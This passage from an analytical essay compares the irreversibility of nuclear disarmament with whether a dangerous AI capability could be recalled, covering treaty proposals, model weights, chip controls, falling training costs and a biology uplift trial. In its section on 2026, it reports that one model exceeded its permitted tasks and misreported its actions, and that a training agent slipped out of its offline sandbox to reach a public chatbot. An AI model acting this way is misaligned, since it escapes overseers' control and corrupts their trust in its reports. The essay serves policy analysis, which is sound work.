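The best reply is that a slow return to the bomb restrains the aggressor as well as the victim. Suppose two rivals each need 60 months to rebuild. If one starts secretly and the other finds out and starts seven months later, the second will be seven months behind, and both will have more than four years to settle the dispute or find allies. This reply fails if one side has dismantled much more of its weapons complex than the other. Ford is right about that danger, which is a good reason for rivals to dismantle together.

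Ford also argues that reversibility has helped disarmament in the past. After the Cold War the United States kept some of the warheads it withdrew as a reserve, and he thinks it would have cut its deployed forces more slowly without this insurance. That is plausible, and the VERTIC authors similarly say that governments may hesitate to disarm if they can never go back. But a reserve reassures its owner more than its rivals. The ability to rebuild may help a government start reducing its arsenal and also make the last reductions harder, because its rivals would worry about how quickly it could rearm.

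He fears that America's weak production capacity has encouraged Russia and China to expand their arsenals. This is harder to assess, because both countries have other reasons to expand.

Finally, Ford thinks politics has mattered more than treaty drafting in the cases where disarmament has lasted. Argentina and Brazil ended their early nuclear work after military rule gave way to democracy. South Africa disarmed as apartheid was ending. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet weapons that they could not maintain or effectively use. This seems right as history, but political relations can get worse again, as Ukraine found. The technical steps are most useful when that happens, because they determine how long a state would need to rebuild its weapons.

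### Where the diplomacy stood after May 2026

Irreversibility entered nuclear diplomacy in 2000, when the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty listed it among 13 steps towards disarmament. In 2010 they promised to apply it, along with verification and transparency, in carrying out their treaty obligations. They did not define it, and Wilton Park's report records that participants in 2024 still disagreed about whether they needed a definition. Some did not want to discuss latency, a state's unused ability to build the bomb, because the subject was too contentious, even though the report calls latency more or less the reverse of irreversibility.

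Britain and Norway have done much to promote the topic. They sponsored a series of meetings from 2022, and in August 2023 they issued a joint statement with Austria and Mexico calling for a common understanding of it. The four countries said the discussion should concentrate on what the nuclear powers do, though Britain had raised the ceiling on its own stockpile only two years earlier. Ritchie, whose research the British Foreign Office funded, acknowledges some people will see Britain's interest as a performance, or as an attempt to prove that disarmament cannot work. He thinks the work is useful anyway, because governments will need it if a chance to disarm ever comes.

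The organisers hoped to submit a working paper to the treaty's 2026 review conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published proposed wording for the conference that describes irreversibility, transparency and verifiability as indispensable for nuclear disarmament. But the conference ended without an agreed document. The members last adopted one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), so their promise from that year is still their latest agreed position on irreversibility.

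Irreversibility does not seem to be why the conference failed. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. He said that more than one section caused difficulties, but that a sentence saying Iran could never seek nuclear weapons was a very important reason for the deadlock. Diplomats told Arms Control Today that the United States insisted on keeping a reference to Iran (*2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Iran refused to accept it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. Single regional disputes had also blocked agreement in 2015 and 2022, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026).

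Hassan Elbahtimy, who co-wrote the VERTIC study, thinks the members came remarkably close to agreement (Elbahtimy, in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*). But IPS (2026) reports that the final draft softened much of the language on what the nuclear powers must do, including on disarmament. The draft also dropped a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). Adopting it might have kept the word "irreversibility" in use without committing anyone to much.

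In late November, Khotcholava wrote for the UN's disarmament research institute that the members were still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy (*The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, 2026). Some useful steps do not need all of them to agree. Wilton Park suggests that nuclear powers could already move material out of their defence programmes and put it under international inspection, or open more of their facilities to inspectors. Either step would give inspectors practice in the kind of work a disarmed world would depend on.

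## Whether a dangerous AI capability could be recalled

The claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb has a close parallel in the debate about artificial intelligence. Some people fear that an AI company will soon build something very dangerous, and ask whether governments could recall it. Recalling a capability means making it unavailable again after somebody has achieved it, which goes much further than withdrawing one product from sale.

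In his 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He argues that humanity is good at drawing balls but cannot put them back, so "we can invent but we cannot un-invent."

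Bostrom's main illustration is an imaginary history in which the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in the 1930s that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might close physics departments and confiscate glass, but somebody would leak the secret or find it again. Even if the resulting wars left nobody able to make the weapon, he thinks the survivors would hand down the idea. If they forgot it, physicists would rediscover it once they resumed nuclear research.

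Schell made much the same argument about the laws of physics, and Bostrom's is strong for the same reason. But his example leaves out the obstacles that have mattered most for the real bomb, because his imaginary weapon needs no scarce material and hardly any skill. He says humanity was lucky that fissile material is so hard to produce. He also allows that a danger could end through "technological regress", and thinks the world would be better off if enriching uranium became harder, though he doubts that anyone could make this happen on purpose. His paper therefore allows for exceptions that his slogan leaves out. The lesson for AI depends on whether it is more like the real bomb or the easy one, and that may change over time.

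### Technologies that states gave up

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of AI, is more hopeful about restraint. His *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) lists technologies that governments or companies delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought them inevitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned. In a later comment, he said his list had about 160 candidate cases, many of which he still had to analyse.

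He thinks people underestimate restraint because they remember the dangerous weapons that exist and forget the ones nobody built. They may also assume that a state gave up a weapon only because it would not have worked. That is sometimes true, and some of his explanations are doubtful. For example, he suggests that early electric cars lost out partly because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but weak batteries seem at least as good an explanation.

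These cases are good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but most are weak evidence about recall, since a government that cancels an atomic aircraft, for example, has nothing to recall. The closest historical cases are weapons that people had already used. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns banned firearms for 250 years, and treaties ended the weather control programmes of the Vietnam era.

Maas is also cautious about applying this history to AI. He thinks restraint was easier when a project took a long time, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable along the way, when a single institution controlled the technology, or when the public disliked it. These conditions are weak or absent for AI, whose developers can sell each new model while they work on the next.

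### Treaties that would halt AI but not recall it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction, has drafted one of the strictest proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from advancing, possibly for decades. The agreement would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for more than 10²². Inspectors would track AI chips, and governments would ban research aimed at superintelligence.

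The proposed treaty would be a halt rather than a recall, because people could keep using the AI they already have. Scher and colleagues argue that "we need to stop before dangerous AI systems have been trained". Once a model that can cause a catastrophe exists, governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. The people who want the strictest treaty therefore agree with a good part of Bostrom's argument. They do not plan on uninventing a dangerous technology, though they are more confident than he is that governments can prevent a particular one from being invented.

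The treaty's limit on computing would make it illegal to train some existing models again from scratch, because they needed several times more computing than it would allow. One is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could still use the copies they had.

Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on computing would not stop AI progress by itself, because developers would still improve their data and algorithms. He mainly examines how such an agreement might end. He looked at existing treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

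How much skill survives a halt in AI development depends partly on whether developers expect the halt to end. Finke warns that if they were confident a fixed-term agreement would lapse, they could spend the time preparing to expand. They would have good reason to keep their teams together, as Schell wanted disarmed states to do. Finke also cites proposals never to develop certain levels of AI, which imply an agreement with no end date. Only a halt like that would resemble the two-generation break that MacKenzie and Spinardi thought might uninvent nuclear weapons.

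### Weights do the work themselves

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are fully explicit knowledge because a computer stores them as files that anyone with access can copy exactly. A bomb drawing is also easy to copy, but it only tells engineers what to build, whereas suitable computers can run the model once the weights are loaded. When Mahdi Obeidi dug up the centrifuge blueprints in his garden, Iraq would still have needed factories and thousands of machines to use them. Someone who dug up a hard drive containing a model's weights would need computers and a person who could set them up.

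In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, published by Rethink Priorities in 2022, Ben Cottier studied GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, and eight similar models. Anyone could download BLOOM, a model about the same size as GPT-3. Cottier thought that one excellent computer science graduate who had taken a relevant course could get BLOOM running in three months. The computing for a day's use, enough to generate 150 million words, would cost about $240. By comparison, he estimated that the final training run for GPT-3 had cost $12 million.

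Using a model on a large scale costs much more than that. Cottier estimated that the largest sensible deployment of such a model would cost $2.6 million, roughly a fifth of the cost of developing it. These figures describe models that are now very old, but it still seems true that most of the skill and expense goes into making the weights, and that a person who has a copy benefits from that work without repeating it. This makes a set of weights more like a stolen bomb than a stolen blueprint, except that weights can be copied.

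A recall would therefore depend on whether the company had published the weights. If it had kept them on its own machines, it could delete every copy, provided no employee or spy had taken one. After publication, strangers in many countries would hold an unknown number of copies. UN inspectors never found Obeidi's blueprints, and a file is easier to hide than a box of papers. A single missed copy could put the model back into circulation.

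Deleting a closed model would also leave its developer with the training data, software, chips and staff to train it again. The next possible obstacle is the skill that retraining requires.

### How much skill it takes to train a model

Training a large model takes some unwritten skill, and the history of GPT-3 gives a rough idea of how much. OpenAI published a paper on the model but not the weights. DeepMind, already a leading laboratory, had a better model of its own within seven months. But the first deliberate replication of GPT-3 came after 23 months, when Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, had also tried but had not succeeded by the time Cottier wrote.

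Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. Data and published ideas were not much of a problem. A core team needed at least two years of collective experience in training models of this type, including practice in diagnosing problems with very large training runs. This sounds like MacKenzie and Spinardi's tacit knowledge, though Cottier calls it talent and expertise.

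Cottier also found that money could partly replace skill. A developer with about $10 million for computing could afford some failed runs, and might manage with four people with two years of combined experience. A developer with only $2 million would have to get nearly everything right, and Cottier thought only the best three to seven laboratories could do that. MacKenzie and Spinardi made a similar point about crude bombs.

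Four people with two years of experience between them is a very low barrier. The American bomb designers said one person needed five years to become useful. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI developers, because the designers worked on the most advanced weapons of their time, whereas Cottier asked what it took to repeat a published result. Companies now publish less about their best models, and training one may well take much more experience. But a government trying to recall a capability would have to worry about people repeating old work as well as doing new work.

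The most useful information about GPT-3 may have been that it worked. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computers. According to Cottier, they had lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that making models larger would improve them so predictably. He ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up its imitators. General Groves likewise thought the most useful information about the atomic bomb was that it worked. Recalling a capability could not make developers forget that it was possible.

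More recent evidence suggests that the necessary skill has spread widely. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, compares the best closed models with the best "open-weight" ones, whose weights anyone can download. Its *Open-weight models* reports, in a finding dated 29 May, that the open models had been about four months behind on average since January 2026. Epoch AI had earlier measured the lag at three months. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025.

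The real gap may be seven or eight months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the public tests underestimate the gap by almost half. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (August 2026) that two recent open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic's closed models so profitable. Either way, the gap is short, and at least four Chinese companies have released strong open models. In 1945, by contrast, Los Alamos was the only place in the world where people knew how to build a bomb.

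The lag measures how closely other companies follow a leader that is still working, so a capability would not necessarily return within four months of a recall. Those companies can read the leader's papers, hire its former staff, and train their own models on its model's answers, a method called distillation. If governments shut down the leader and its rivals together, there would be no leader left to follow. The lag is more useful for estimating how long only a few companies might have a dangerous capability. If recent patterns continued, a government would have four to eight months between a closed model first achieving the capability and the public being able to download a similar model. The companies that make open models could decide not to publish one that they considered too dangerous.

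### Chips as the counterpart of fissile material

If weights are easy to copy and the skill is common, control has to depend on something physical. AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium is a large stock of advanced chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them. They are expensive and specialised, only a few companies can make them, and a data centre full of them uses enough electricity to be noticed. Scher and colleagues therefore build their treaty around chips. They would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

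AI chips are harder to control than uranium. A state can seal its enriched uranium in a vault and run its power stations on other fuel, but businesses use AI chips every day for work that nobody wants to ban. Inspectors therefore have to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and colleagues hope for tamper-resistant devices on the chips that could report this, and would rely on inspectors with physical access until such devices exist.

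Chip controls also work better against training than against use. Sixteen H100s are far too few to train a leading model in a reasonable time, but they are probably enough to run many existing ones for a small group. A group that already had dangerous weights might not need to exceed the treaty's chip limit.

How fast a state could break such an agreement depends on what it was allowed to keep. Finke notes that the fastest construction of a leading data centre so far took about four months. He recommends setting the notice period for leaving at the same length, so that states could respond if an outsider acquired the chips and began to build. Scher and colleagues accept that leaving the chips in place might allow a state to break out quickly. They estimate that if governments scrapped the existing chips and the factories that supply them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild,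 which would give others much more time to notice and intervene.

They decided against scrapping the chips because they wanted people to keep the benefits of present AI. South Africa made a similar compromise when it kept its uranium, and the VERTIC study's levels of irreversibility involve the same choice. The steps that would slow rebuilding most would also hurt civilian users most. For AI the harm would be much larger, because far more of the economy depends on chips than on enriched uranium.

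### Why waiting could make recall harder

MacKenzie and Spinardi expected time to help with disarmament, because skills fade as the people who have them retire. Time could make an AI capability harder to recall, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three each year.

At a threefold yearly fall in the computing required, a developer needs a ninth of the original amount after two years and 1/243 after five. If the yearly fall were sixfold, the developer would need 1/7,776 after five years. The table applies several rates to a training run that costs $100 million today, assuming that the price of computing does not change. The 1.3-fold rate is an invented example of slow progress.

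| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Cost after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1.3-fold | $77 million | $46 million | $27 million |
| Threefold | $33 million | $3.7 million | $410,000 |
| Sixfold | $17 million | $460,000 | $13,000 |

At the threefold rate, a small company could afford in five years what only a large one can afford today. At the sixfold rate, a hobbyist could afford it.

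Figures from Epoch AI suggest that a decline of this kind is real. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. DeepSeek used about a fifth as many for the May 2025 version of R1, which scored 16 points higher on Epoch's index of ability, twice the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026. The comparison is rough because R1's developers could learn from earlier work by others, and the count of calculations leaves out failed experiments.

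The same arithmetic shows how long a fixed limit would last. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, 66 times the limit in the draft treaty. If the number of calculations required fell threefold a year, a developer could train an equally capable model within the limit in slightly less than four years. After about eight years, the developer would need fewer than 10²² calculations and would no longer have to ask for approval. At the sixfold rate, this would take less than two and a half years and about five years, respectively. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. AI would then be more like Bostrom's easy bomb than the real one. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, or should.

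Nothing comparable has happened to fissile material. Centrifuges have made uranium easier to enrich, as Kemp argues, but a bomb still needs a substantial amount of fissile material. Physics sets a minimum that better designs can approach but not go below. AI may have a similar limit, but nobody knows where it is.

However, the threefold fall depends on researchers trying new algorithms and preparing better data. If they stopped, it should slow down, which is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, few enough for governments to check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. If these people moved to other work and trained no successors, their unwritten skill would begin to fade, and recalling the capability would then become easier over time.

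It is hard to say how much the fall would slow. Developers could still apply ideas that others had published but not yet combined. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself reduced the computing needed about sevenfold, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. One secret discovery on that scale would undo about two years of restraint. Existing AI systems, which people would still be using under the draft treaty, could also help with the research.

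Chips have been improving separately. Cottier estimates that the final training run for OPT-175B cost about a seventh as much as GPT-3's two years earlier, partly because the newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Banning only AI research or only new chips would therefore stop just part of the fall in cost. Nobody has tried either ban, so the threefold figure describes a rapidly growing field and is a poor forecast for one that governments had closed.

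### What companies withheld in 2026

In 2026 companies stopped or delayed work on powerful AI models several times, but these events were not recalls. On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on those points.

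OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, but there is no report that it deleted the weights. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company was still trying to make Astra or its successors safe enough to release. It had already announced GPT-6 Astra that month. It had added two more models to the series the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*.

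OpenAI had also paused some of its work a few days earlier. On 20 September an AI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, found a way to reach a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better precautions. The pause resembles the American halt in nuclear testing that began in 1958, during which the laboratories kept their staff, records and weapons. A few weeks or months is also far too short a time for anyone to forget how to train a model.

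The temporary suspension of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 was not a recall either, because someone had to keep the model for access to be restored later.

For a real recall, OpenAI would have had to delete the weights and every copy, make sure that no rival had a similar model, and prevent its own staff and everyone else from training another. No company could do all this alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and Finke assumes a lead of about seven months.

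These decisions could still matter for recall because they were made before release, when a company that finds a problem may have the only copies of the weights and deleting them would achieve the most. The events of 2026 show that at least one leading company will sometimes accept a delay at that stage, but they provide no evidence that it would destroy a model that was expensive to train.

### Whether AI can replace hands-on teaching

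AI could also make other technologies, including nuclear weapons, harder to uninvent. If a chatbot could teach the skills that people now learn from colleagues, a team that had lost its experienced members would recover faster. Such a chatbot would do much more than the search tools Los Alamos already uses on its old weapons documents.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of this so far. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received training only in safety and how to use a chatbot. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to work out which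 materials to ask for. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet without AI. The other half could also use the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The main measure was whether a participant finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference far too small to be meaningful. On this measure, AI did not appear to help novices overcome the practical barrier.

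The trial was too small to establish that, because only nine people finished the central tasks. A trial of this size would more likely than not have failed to detect even a doubling of the success rate. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none, and a very large one seems unlikely for those models and users.

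Other results also suggest some benefit. On the cell culture task, 69 percent of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got at least that far. AI seems to have helped people start and keep going more than it helped them finish.

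The chatbots did worst when participants needed exact technical answers. In the molecular cloning task, they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

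The results are already somewhat out of date. Later models may make fewer of these mistakes, and people may have become better at using them. Eight weeks is also a short time, and a novice working alone is a poor stand-in for a national programme, whose trained scientists could help each other. Those scientists might get more from a chatbot because they would notice its mistakes, or less because they already knew most of what it could tell them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience in biology changed the effect of AI, but nearly all their participants were beginners.

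Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. This fits the idea of tacit knowledge, since a video can show a movement that is hard to put into words. It also suggests that people can acquire some of this knowledge without meeting anyone who has it. Five people completed the central tasks using only the internet and practice.

Someone trying to relearn how to make a bomb would find much less to watch, because governments keep most of the practical details secret. A chatbot trained only on public material would have the same gaps. But if the United States disarmed and wanted its weapons skills to fade, it would have to decide what to do with Los Alamos's filmed interviews as well as the drawings.
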